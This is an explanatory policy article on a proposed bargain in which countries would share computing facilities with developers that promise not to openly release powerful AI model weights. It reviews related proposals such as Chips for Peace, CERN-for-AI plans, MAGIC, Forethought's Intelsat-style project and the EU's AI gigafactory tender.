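# Shared international computing facilities in exchange for not releasing AI model weights

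## What is the proposed exchange, and where did the idea come from?

Under the proposed exchange, a group of countries would jointly build or fund a large computing facility and give time on it to developers or governments that commit not to publish the weights of certain powerful AI models. The aim is to limit such releases, which cannot be undone. No group of countries has yet set up such an exchange. Since 2023, AI governance researchers have developed parts of the idea separately, partly by analogy with the deals states made over nuclear technology.

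### Weights, release and computing

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well on its training data. Running the model, which is called inference, means using the trained weights to answer a request. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further to change how it behaves.

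The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a scale of how much developers hand over when they release a model. Outsiders cannot use a fully closed model, such as Google's Flamingo, at all. With hosted access, as for Anthropic's Claude 4, users send requests to machines that the provider controls, and some providers also let customers adapt a model this way. Users can download open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and run them themselves. A fully open release adds the training data and code. The important boundary is between hosted access and downloadable weights, because downloaded weights sit on machines that the developer does not control. "Open release" refers to everything past that boundary.

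Training and running an AI model both take specialised chips. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) explain that using more computing in training generally produces a more capable model, and that using more when the model is run improves its results on mathematics and reasoning problems. They estimate that the computing used to train two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, cost $78 million and $191 million. Analysts usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability of their time.

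### Why one release is enough

Supporters and critics of open release agree that it is irreversible. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter in favour of open models, the signatories concede that the original developer cannot control released weights. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that users can remove a model's safety guardrails with minimal effort. A provider that discovers a dangerous capability in a model it hosts can block requests, correct the model or switch it off. After an open release, it can publish a safer version, but the old one stays in circulation.

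Preventing an irreversible release would be easier if only one developer had to be persuaded. Suppose five companies can each train a model that gives an unskilled attacker real help with breaking into computer networks. If four keep their weights private and the fifth publishes, anyone can download the capability, and the four have only delayed this until the fifth caught up. Carbon emissions are different because a country that cuts its own lowers the total even if its neighbours do nothing. With weights, the outcome depends on the holdout, a developer or state that could release a powerful model and refuses to join the agreement. The holdout may gain more from releasing its model as others join, because people will have fewer rival models to download.

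The number of potential holdouts tends to rise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, told the US government that it expected better chips and more efficient algorithms to let more actors train models comparable to the closed frontier systems, and that it expected some of those actors to share the weights. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that pace, a model that took $78 million of computing to train would take about $8 million two years later and less than $1 million after four.

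Most developers now releasing capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among these models. It cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading ones trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already keep their frontier weights private, so a promise from them would change little. The exchange has to appeal to the companies that release their weights, or to the government that can overrule them.

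The Chinese government has not settled its own position on open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July for the encouragement of open source, and in the same speech called for security and controllability. On 16 October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts hosted access through a programming interface. If Chinese regulators count worldwide publication as overseas deployment, the controls would restrict the release of these models' weights while still allowing hosted access. That is roughly the distinction the exchange needs, and China would be adopting it for its own reasons, without receiving anything in return.

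States may also have reasons to prefer that releases continue. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) said in a 2024 report that countries subject to American chip controls would not need to invest as much in hardware if they could download high-performing models. Published weights therefore partly substitute for the computing that a shared facility would offer.

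### The exchange in four parts

The states that fund and control the facility make the offer. Countries with little computing capacity of their own have the clearest reason to pool it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75%, and describes the resulting barriers as too high for mid-sized economies to overcome alone. The recipient could be a company, which controls its weights directly, or a government, which would have the much larger task of being responsible for every developer in its territory.

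The benefit is time on the facility's chips to train or run models. Remote access has an advantage over a gift of hardware because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw it as needed. Members might also offer hosted access to models the facility has trained.

In return, the recipient promises not to release certain model weights openly. A narrow promise would cover only models trained at the facility. Recipients could accept it easily, but they could still publish whatever they train at home, so it would not address the holdout problem. A wide promise would cover every model above some level of capability, wherever the recipient trains it. This would address the problem, but recipients would give up much more for the same computing time.

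The last part of the exchange is the response to a breach. The operators can cut off the recipient's access, but they cannot retrieve the weights, so the prospect of losing future access has to deter the recipient in advance. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) raises a related worry about benefit sharing in general, that a state might defect from an agreement and still keep shared assets such as computing and model weights. Remote access prevents the recipient from keeping the chips, but not from keeping a model that it trained on them and copied out.

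### Three sources of the idea

Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, sketched four international institutions for AI. One of them, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. Because states might see little reason to join, the paper lists inducements, such as making access to AI technology or computing resources conditional on participation. A footnote adds that the cloud industry and the chip supply chain are concentrated in a small number of countries. The paper also mentions a penalty for staying out. States could restrict imports of AI from uncertified countries, much as they refuse flights from jurisdictions that the international aviation body has not certified.

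Another of the four institutions, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would develop or buy advanced AI and distribute it among members. The authors suggest, "more speculatively", that countries could earn membership by joining a regime of stricter regulation or limits on military AI. They acknowledge the difficulty of spreading the benefits of powerful general-purpose systems without spreading the dangerous systems themselves. This is the earliest of the three sources, and it already makes access to computing conditional on adopting standards and accepting monitoring, though only in half a sentence. A state could meet both conditions and still let its companies publish weights, unless the standards forbade it.

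O'Keefe's plan is more complete. Its name recalls "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology, and it joins three commitments:

- Members regulate frontier AI within their own borders to common safety standards.
- Members that gain most from AI share the benefits, above all with states in the Global South.
- Members coordinate, through export controls and other tools, so that outsiders cannot undermine the first two commitments.

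Benefit sharing compensates states for the cost of regulation, and non-proliferation keeps non-members from profiting from lax rules. O'Keefe proposes expelling states that break their commitments, which would cut them off from the hardware and software for frontier AI. He wrote in 2024 that the United States and its allies could impose such a cutoff because they contributed more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain.

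On weights, Chips for Peace comes closer to the exchange than the other two sources. O'Keefe would extend export controls to the weights of models known to present a large risk, and would require developers to secure frontier weights against theft. Publishing such a model would defeat both measures, so a ban on open release seems to follow, although he does not list one among the terms. The benefits he proposes match the exchange less closely. His examples are subsidised access to deployed models, help with adapting them to local needs, dedicated inference capacity, training of local experts, and cash. Inference capacity lets a country run models that others have built, but it would be of little use to a company that wants to train its own frontier model, and the exchange is meant to stop such companies from releasing their weights. O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether members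 can verify compliance at an acceptable cost, that the plan may have to compete with Chinese offers of technology with fewer conditions, and that China is trying to build its own chip industry.

The idea of a shared facility comes from a GovAI report by Dennis and colleagues, who divide benefit sharing into resources, access to AI systems, and money. Under resources, they propose that states or multilateral organisations create a pool of computing modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and grant access by agreed criteria. They give several geopolitical reasons for sharing. Safety standards pose a collective action problem because all states may gain from them but each is tempted to ignore them, and benefits that depend on taking part can change that calculation. Sharing may also ease a race by making it less harmful to lose. They doubt that this always holds, because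 some models of AI competition suggest that technology transfers that narrow the gap can draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

The report therefore contains both a shared pool and a reason to attach conditions to it, but it does not make access depend on withholding model weights. The criteria it suggests are the user's location and whether the work would benefit low- and middle-income countries. It also lists open-source models as one way to share access to AI, so it treats open release as a benefit that rich countries might give, whereas the exchange would require recipients to give it up. The report also warns that some conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models, could undermine a recipient's ability to build its own capabilities.

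### Newer proposals

Several later plans resemble parts of the exchange, but none offers computing time in return for a promise not to release weights. The closest is *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which includes a US-led partnership of allies that would jointly acquire a computing cluster and use it to train a frontier model. Users in member countries would then get hosted access to the model, or the partnership would securely transfer the weights to licensed bodies in each country. Members would share the cluster and keep the weights off the open internet, but they would receive a model rather than computing time, and the limits on weights would apply to that model.

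Other writers rely on controls or threats. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a club of close American allies with export controls on chips, large clusters and frontier weights. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys eight proposals on international AI agreements. Four set numerical limits, and the outright bans on large training runs start at between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations. These limits cap the computing a developer may use, but a developer could still put a model trained below the cap online for anyone to download. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want the United States to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual agreement on slowing AI development.

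Governments have begun to discuss a different inducement. At the G7 summit in June 2026, leaders considered giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models so that they could build stronger cyber defences, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. At about the same time, China's top diplomat was calling for a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Stan (2026) in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*. Like the proposed exchange, the G7 idea would offer allies something they lack, but they would get the use of a finished model rather than shared computing facilities.

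Current deals that trade computing for a promise about publication usually require openness, the opposite of the proposed exchange. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, found that cloud companies' research credits often come with a requirement to publish the research openly, and that public supercomputing centres seek out open developers as partners. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for American companies that release weights, which would encourage them to publish.

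*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also gives a principled reason for this practice, arguing that pooled computing "has redistributed effort without redistributing power" if the weights of the model it trains are then closed off. Its preferred example is BLOOM, a language model that a large collaboration built on shared computing and then released. On this view, open weights are part of what contributors are owed, and countries that pay for a facility but give up open release would need some other share in the result, such as guaranteed hosted access and a say in how the models are used.

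## What do plans for an international AI laboratory say about releasing weights?

Researchers and politicians have proposed several AI laboratories that many countries would own together, usually called a "CERN for AI". The plans differ on whether to release weights. Under one, the laboratory would publish every model it trains. Under another, it would be the only place in the world allowed to train an advanced model, and outsiders would never see the weights. Some plans have rules that cover only the laboratory's own models, so they do not bind anyone who stays out. A few also limit what companies in member countries do elsewhere.

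### CERN's duty to publish

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), limits the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and forbids military work. It also requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. CERN Courier links both clauses to public awareness, soon after the Second World War, of what nuclear technology could do. Openness presumably helped to show that CERN was not designing weapons.

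An AI laboratory that copied this clause would find it hard to keep its weights private, because weights are, fairly literally, the result of an experiment. A lawyer could argue that a paper describing the training run satisfies the duty, but researchers who had joined a "CERN" for AI would have good grounds to ask for the model itself.

CERN's duty to publish applies to the laboratory but not to its member states. Member states promise to help with the exchange of scientific information, but each may withhold anything it considers harmful to its security. Under the convention, they may also run accelerators at home, and CERN need only cooperate with national laboratories and try not to duplicate their work. Sharing computing facilities in exchange for unreleased weights would require almost the reverse: the shared facility would keep some of its results private, and members' developers would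 accept limits on what they publish at home.

CERN licenses some inventions to companies on the condition that they are not put to military use. Its *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* explains that a contract can forbid such use, whereas publishing a technology cannot prevent it. The same reasoning applies to model weights, except that a court could stop a company from misusing a licensed detector design but could not recall a model the company had posted online.

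### Rules for the laboratory's own models

The plan closest to CERN's example came from LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets for training AI models. *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) called on the EU, the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to pay for a facility with at least 100,000 of the best AI chips. Machine-learning and supercomputing researchers would run it, and democratically elected institutions would oversee it. The facility would publish models comparable to GPT-4 and let researchers see the training data. Small companies and public bodies could adapt the models on their own machines, without depending on a few large corporations.

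The petition was partly a reply to calls for a slowdown in AI research. It argued that during a slowdown companies and states would continue their work out of public view, while public researchers would lose the chance to examine advanced systems. It treated openness as a safety measure because more people could look for faults. The facility would include safety laboratories for high-risk work, with graded security levels like those used in biology, but the results of that work would also be public. A high-containment biology laboratory can publish its findings while keeping the pathogen inside. With AI, the weights correspond to the pathogen, and the petition has no rule for a model that is dangerous because anyone can run it. Members would have contributed money and oversight without accepting any limits on releasing weights. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), the page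 where supporters signed, records 3,627 signatures and lists the petition as unsuccessful.

The CERN comparison gained official backing in 2024, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. *CERN for AI*, a report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, listed nine features such an institution would need, including an "adaptive approach to open source". It put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, mainly to secure competitive computing. At the time, the eight supercomputers of EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers, held a total of about 32,000 specialised AI chips. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year.

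*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) explains what "adaptive" could mean. The laboratory would begin by publishing its models, so that start-ups could build on them without paying for the training. Once a model posed too great a risk for publication, for instance in cyberattacks or synthetic biology, the laboratory would license the weights to qualified firms instead. Those firms would sell services based on the model and help fund the laboratory's research. If the security concerns became extreme, the laboratory would keep the weights and run the model for customers itself. The income from running it might exceed the cost of the research, and members could share the surplus.

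The plan treats hosted access as the exception. When a research programme ends after five to seven years, the laboratory would typically publish or license its main results, and only rarely sell them through its own product team. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of reaching the frontier. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* noted in late 2025 that the most advanced closed models had reportedly already crossed the risk thresholds at which developers strongly protect their weights. A laboratory that caught up with those models would have to limit publication to its own weaker models. A country that joined in the hope of strong open models would be disappointed, unless it had understood from the start that the laboratory would stop publishing them once it succeeded.

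Licensing has its own weakness, because every licensed firm holds a copy of the weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2024 paper by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, compares licensed weights to the low-enriched uranium that a central plant ships to power stations. Inspectors check that power stations do not divert the uranium, and Belfield argues that someone would similarly have to check that licensees neither copy the model nor retrain it to give it dangerous abilities. The comparison understates the problem in one respect, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so no gap appears in the records as it would if fuel were stolen.

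The *Blueprint*, whose authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is for "bridge powers", its term for mid-sized economies with strong researchers and some computing of their own. It projects that in 2028 the hardware for a leading training cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion in 2025, and a single leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from about $0.5 billion. Members would pool researchers, data and computing, including the EU's planned AI gigafactories.

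The plan addresses the release of weights in an endnote, which says the founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for members, release them openly, or combine these approaches. Elsewhere the plan assumes licensing, but only for illustration. Leaving the choice open makes sense in a document meant to attract governments, which might otherwise quarrel over release before agreeing on anything else. It also means that a government could endorse the whole plan and still favour publishing all the weights.

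Two of the paper's arguments have opposite implications for releasing weights. The paper warns bridge powers against relying on other countries' open models, because security agencies in the leading states will probably press developers to stop publishing once the models become dangerous enough. A bridge-power laboratory whose models reached the same level would presumably face the same pressure. Another endnote, however, lists as a benefit that members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold the technology, so a joint project would spread it more widely than a single state would. That is a drawback for anyone trying to prevent open release. It suggests that the founders would need to include a rule on weights in the first agreement, because a later vote would have to overcome opposition from every member that gains from wider access.

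Neither the Centre for Future Generations nor the *Blueprint* asks member countries to restrain their own companies, so a company could still train and publish its own model under either plan. The *Blueprint* does expect a shared base model to change what companies do, because they could concentrate on adapting it and building applications, much as private firms use public roads and power grids without building their own.

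### Limits on members' own companies

Belfield rejects the CERN comparison for frontier AI. CERN, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project could include rival powers because their work had little military use. He prefers the example of the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied countries shared costs with the United States and received different levels of access according to what they paid. He estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 might use 10<sup>29</sup> computing operations and need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the other plans' budgets.

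His allied partnership would attract private developers without banning their work. If a pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively, for a set period. The older generation would then go to licensed companies in member countries. A developer that stayed outside could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's models, but it would be a chip generation behind. Members could use the shared model, and their companies would give up priority access to the newest chips.

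Two other parts of Belfield's scheme could affect the release of weights. Under the domestic regulation he describes, a government could eventually refuse to authorise the deployment of a high-risk frontier model that had failed independent tests. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would then spread such regulation abroad. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a state unless an international AI agency had found that the state met the agency's safety standards. A state would therefore receive chips in return for regulating its developers, and the regulation could include the power to block an open release.

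This plan comes closest to the exchange, but it offers the right to buy chips instead of time on a shared machine, and the condition is a whole system of regulation instead of a specific promise about weights. Belfield argues that the threat of losing access would keep working because chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a state that was cut off would soon fall behind. But China, home to most of the likely holdouts, already faces restrictions on advanced chips, so the agreement would offer it relief from them. Belfield notes that the agreement would at least give Chinese buyers a way to regain access if inspectors could verify their government's assurances.

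Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a joint laboratory that would be the only institution allowed to train models above a set amount of computing. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. The suggested limit is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4 (2 × 10<sup>25</sup>). Member governments would order cloud companies to block larger runs, and would refuse to export AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

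This plan would rule out open release of MAGIC's advanced models. The laboratory would have no internet connection, and staff who broke their secrecy agreements could go to prison. Even researchers from member countries would see its work only after vetting. Members would share in scientific results, such as new medicines, and later in the profits from general-purpose systems that the laboratory judged safe. A footnote adds that MAGIC might also run a "compute bank", a central store of computing that people could use remotely under monitoring. Together with the ban on large training runs, this comes close to the exchange of shared computing for restraint at home. The footnote does not develop the idea, and the plan explicitly sets aside whether states would accept the ban.

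Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, offers a more detailed version of the same bargain in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It presents the plan as work in progress and says the details are probably wrong. It calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications system. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty would let a member allow a run above 10<sup>27</sup> operations if the project approved it and inspectors could confirm that the model would not learn to automate AI research to a meaningful degree.

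Forethought gives the most attention to how the weights would be stored. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt them and give each founding government a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The main purpose is to stop the United States, which would host half the computing, from seizing the models. The encryption would also stop any single member from publishing the weights. It would protect stored weights better than weights in use, because computers ordinarily have to decrypt weights to run them.

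The draft treaty allows the project to release weights, as a major decision requiring more than a simple majority. But the treaty's stated purpose seems to rule out releasing the weights of powerful models. The project must build "secure" AI, which the draft defines partly as models that nobody could realistically alter to make them unsafe. Releasing a dangerous model's weights would contradict that aim unless researchers found a reliable way to stop users from retraining the model.

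Forethought's draft also offers terms to countries that do not join. A country would be "in good standing" if it had not trained a model above the limit without permission and had not attacked members. It would receive a share of the profits, hosted access to some models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade with members. The benefits do not include computing, because the draft reserves the right to buy frontier chips for full members.

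| Plan | Purpose | Size | Release rule for its own models | Duty on members' own companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuhmann and colleagues (LAION) | Open alternative to large AI companies | At least 100,000 AI chips | Publish them | None |
| Petropoulos and colleagues (Centre for Future Generations) | Trustworthy general-purpose AI for Europe | €30–35 billion over three years | Publish, then license, then host, as risk rises | None |
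| *Blueprint* | Frontier AI for countries other than the US and China | Pooled clusters; a leading one may cost $20.6 billion in 2028 | Founders decide; licensing assumed for illustration | None; companies expected to build on the shared model |
| Belfield | Allied frontier development under US leadership | Tens of millions of H100-equivalents by 2030 | Hosted access, or weights for licensed bodies | Pre-release tests; newest chips go to the partnership first |
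| Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC) | Sole, safety-focused developer of advanced AI | One site, or fewer than ten linked laboratories | Secrecy; verified-safe results shared with members | No training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
| Forethought | AGI under a US-led coalition | Runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than otherwise | Encrypted and split among founders; release needs a special majority | No training above 10<sup>27</sup> operations without approval |

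The plans in the last two rows limit training rather than the release of weights. A company that sells hosted access to its own frontier model would lose that business under a training ban. Under the exchange, it would keep its model and customers and would only have to stop offering the weights for download. Members of MAGIC or Forethought's project would therefore give up much more than the exchange requires.

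Training limits also leave companies free to publish any model below the threshold, and Forethought's threshold is about fifty times the computing that Belfield attributes to GPT-4. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that computing becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve, and would lower their limit over time, while Forethought would let the project adjust its threshold. A promise about weights could instead refer to what a model can do, but someone would then have to test each model before its release.

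### Does joining remove the reason to release?

Most of the plans rely, explicitly or implicitly, on the idea that countries in a joint project will have less need for their own models. Rose Hadshar, who worked with the philosopher Will MacAskill on Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), made this argument directly when a reader objected that a project with many member countries could hardly keep its technology from spreading. Hadshar replied that the project could limit its membership, require strong security and distribute the weights only in encrypted pieces. She added, crediting MacAskill, that membership removes countries' incentive to develop frontier AI themselves and potentially release it openly. If that is right, members would give up very little by promising not to release weights, because they would have none they wanted to publish.

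The argument is strongest for a mid-sized state that mainly wants reliable access to good AI. On the *Blueprint*'s projections, a single leading cluster will soon cost more than most such states would spend alone. A share in a joint cluster would give them that access for much less, and their finance ministries would have a strong case against also funding a national model.

But states also want models of their own so that nobody can cut them off. The *Blueprint*'s case rests largely on the fear that a foreign supplier might degrade or withdraw its service. Forethought's project would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to decide most ordinary questions alone, so a member worried about depending on the United States would still have a reason to support a developer at home. Some Intelsat members built domestic and regional satellite systems even though they had free access to Intelsat's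 inventions and technical data.

Hadshar's argument is also about countries, but companies publish most of the weights. The Paris company Mistral, for example, trains open-weight models. If France joined a European laboratory, Mistral would still have whatever commercial reasons it has for publishing. It might stop training large models if the laboratory licensed it a better one, and the licence could forbid publication. The licence would then restrain Mistral, but only as long as the shared model stayed better than what the company could build itself. If Mistral kept training its own models, French membership would change nothing unless France also accepted a duty to regulate the company.

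Forethought's draft treaty includes such a duty, which suggests that the group does not expect incentives to be enough. Hadshar's point is more convincing as a reason why members might accept a ban than as a reason not to have one. A government that has a share in the best available model loses less by stopping its companies from training or publishing a rival.

The benefits of membership don't reach countries outside the laboratory, and several plans would leave China out. The *Blueprint* is for countries other than the United States and China. Belfield thinks that including an adversary in the joint project would create an unacceptable risk of espionage. Petropoulos and colleagues would start with the EU, its close neighbours and trusted research partners such as Canada. Hausenloy and colleagues hope that the United States and China might lead MAGIC together. Forethought would encourage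 China to join, though not as a founder, and would leave Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make it easier for China to join. Under the plans that exclude China, a Chinese company would have at least as much reason to publish a model as before.

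## What do Europe's public supercomputers and gigafactories ask of those who use them?

None of the laboratories in those plans exists yet. The nearest working example of a shared facility is EuroHPC, which gives out time on the supercomputers it buys. In July 2026 it also invited companies to build much larger sites, called AI gigafactories, and promised to buy part of their computing. Any attempt at the exchange in Europe would probably use these sites. The EU has so far used computing time to encourage developers to publish their models, so that policy would have to be reversed first.

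### Supercomputers and AI factories

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) has deployed 12 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Researchers, companies and public bodies across Europe can apply for time on them. JUPITER, in Germany, is among the ten most powerful systems in the world. That count includes Alice Recoque in France, although EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gives 2027 as its arrival date.

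EuroHPC is also setting up 19 AI factories, which combine computing for AI with free support for start-ups and small companies. In the preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the law that created the gigafactories, ministers wrote that even the most advanced AI factories can develop mainly middle-range models. They expected next-generation frontier models to need sites with at least three to four times as many advanced chips. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) estimates that JUPITER, the most powerful AI factory, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. Three to four times that is roughly 75,000 to 100,000, the two gigafactory sizes in the tender.

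### The gigafactory tender

EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July 2026 and plans to choose up to seven consortia of companies and public bodies, each of which would build and run one gigafactory. The well-known figure of 75,000 chips applies only after an expansion that governments have not yet funded. A medium-sized site could open with 25,000 H100-equivalents, only slightly more than JUPITER has now.

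| | Medium sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site for the expansion, if the next budget allows | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
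| Bids due | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

The consortium pays to build and run its site, which EuroHPC expects to cost at least €4–5 billion. The public authorities promise to buy computing time at an agreed price for five years, and this guaranteed income should help the consortium raise money. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the site's computing infrastructure, which excludes the building and the running costs. Participating states must spend at least as much as the EU.

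The EU has committed €1 billion to phase 1. Another €4 billion would support the expansion, but only if the EU includes it in its 2028–2034 budget and sets up a successor to EuroHPC. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, contrasted the €1 billion with the €30 billion that the EU advertised for the whole scheme, and pointed out that the chips would still be American.

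The timetable has slipped several times. Bids were originally due on 12 November. In October EuroHPC moved the date to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of early offers means little, because bidders for large contracts usually wait until the last days. The next delay is more revealing, because it was meant to give governments time to finish their budget procedures and commit their share of the money. A 5 November update to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027.

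That update left the December date for large sites unchanged, but that date has since moved too. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported on 30 November that bidders now have until 30 December to prepare their proposals. In the meantime, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), Brussels began asking for more powerful chips, which pushes consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive models.

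The European Commission still expects to award contracts in early 2027. A winning consortium then has up to 18 months to open its site, so phase 1 could begin as late as the second half of 2028. The expansion would take up to another year once the money arrived.

### Who may build the sites, and who else would pay

Each consortium needs a coordinator under European control and a host company based in an EU country. Its other members can come from elsewhere, including any country in the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and countries that have signed certain technology agreements with the EU. In practice, this admits American, British, Japanese and Indian companies and excludes Chinese ones, as Economía Digital's *La Unión Europea veta a las empresas chinas* (2026) reported.

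The Spanish and Catalan governments are bidding for a large site as part of a consortium that also includes Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton have teamed up to bid for another in the Nordic-Baltic region (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

American companies will be involved even in sites where they have no ownership stake. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia obtain hardware, and American cloud companies may become the sites' largest customers. Public purchases will cover only part of the cost, and bidders have to show they can sell the remaining capacity, for example with letters of intent from future customers.

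Open Future, a European think tank that campaigns for publicly owned and open AI, explains in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) why the gigafactories would depend on the big cloud providers as customers. Few others have enough demand to make an investment of this size profitable, and many European data centres already depend on long contracts with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The tender allows these "anchor customers" to run their own services on the capacity they rent, largely outside the rules meant to keep the sites under European control. Open Future considers this contradictory because the EU wants the gigafactories to reduce its dependence on the same companies.

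KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI association, raised a similar concern before the tender opened. In a March letter, it asked EuroHPC to reject any consortium in which non-European cloud providers held a dominant or controlling position. The rule on coordinators partly meets that request, but these providers can still rent capacity. If Microsoft rented a third of a gigafactory, it would decide what its customers had to promise about their models, and a customer could train a model there and publish the weights.

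### Who may use them

The rules depend on who bought the computing time. The EU can give its own share only to users in a member state or in a country associated with one of three EU funding programmes, such as the research programme Horizon Europe. This time is free for public bodies, for small companies and "scale-ups" working on their own innovations, and for larger companies doing EU-funded research. EuroHPC's Governing Board sets the detailed conditions and can rebalance access if one type of user takes too much.

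In written answers to governments' questions before the tender opened, EuroHPC JU said it was up to each state to allocate and use the computing time it buys.

The consortium can sell the remaining capacity to customers anywhere in the world, subject to security screening. The screening covers the whole site, including the parts that cloud companies rent and resell. If an access agreement with a company from outside the EU might raise concerns about the Union's security or strategic interests, a public governance body that includes the Commission and the states funding the site must approve it beforehand. Governments can therefore veto some foreign users, even on capacity they have not bought. They could argue that a foreign company planning to publish a dangerous model is a security concern and refuse it, but they could not use this veto against a European company with the same plan.

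### How much computing could carry a condition

Governments could most easily attach a promise about model weights to the computing time bought with public money. Under the regulation, the EU and the states receive time in proportion to what they pay. If the EU pays the maximum 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure and the states match it, together they control 34% of the capacity.

In phase 1, the seven sites would have at least 220,000 H100-equivalents (four times 25,000 plus three times 40,000), with a public share of about 75,000. After the expansion, the total would reach at least 600,000 and the public share about 204,000. The EU would allocate half of the public share and the states the other half.

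The EU pays €100 million or 17% of the computing cost of a medium site in phase 1, whichever is lower. If states match that, the public share falls below 34% once the computing costs more than about €590 million. If it cost €1 billion, €100 million each from the EU and the states would buy 20% of the site, or 5,000 H100-equivalents out of 25,000. States can spend more than the EU does, although EU state aid rules limit the extra.

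Much of the public time is also unsuitable for training models. EuroHPC will devote half of the initial time at medium sites, and 40% at large ones, to ready-made AI services for public administrations and small companies. That leaves about 41,000 H100-equivalents across all seven sites for users to develop their own models. The ready-made services could still be useful in the exchange because they include hosted access to finished models, which some states may want more than raw computing.

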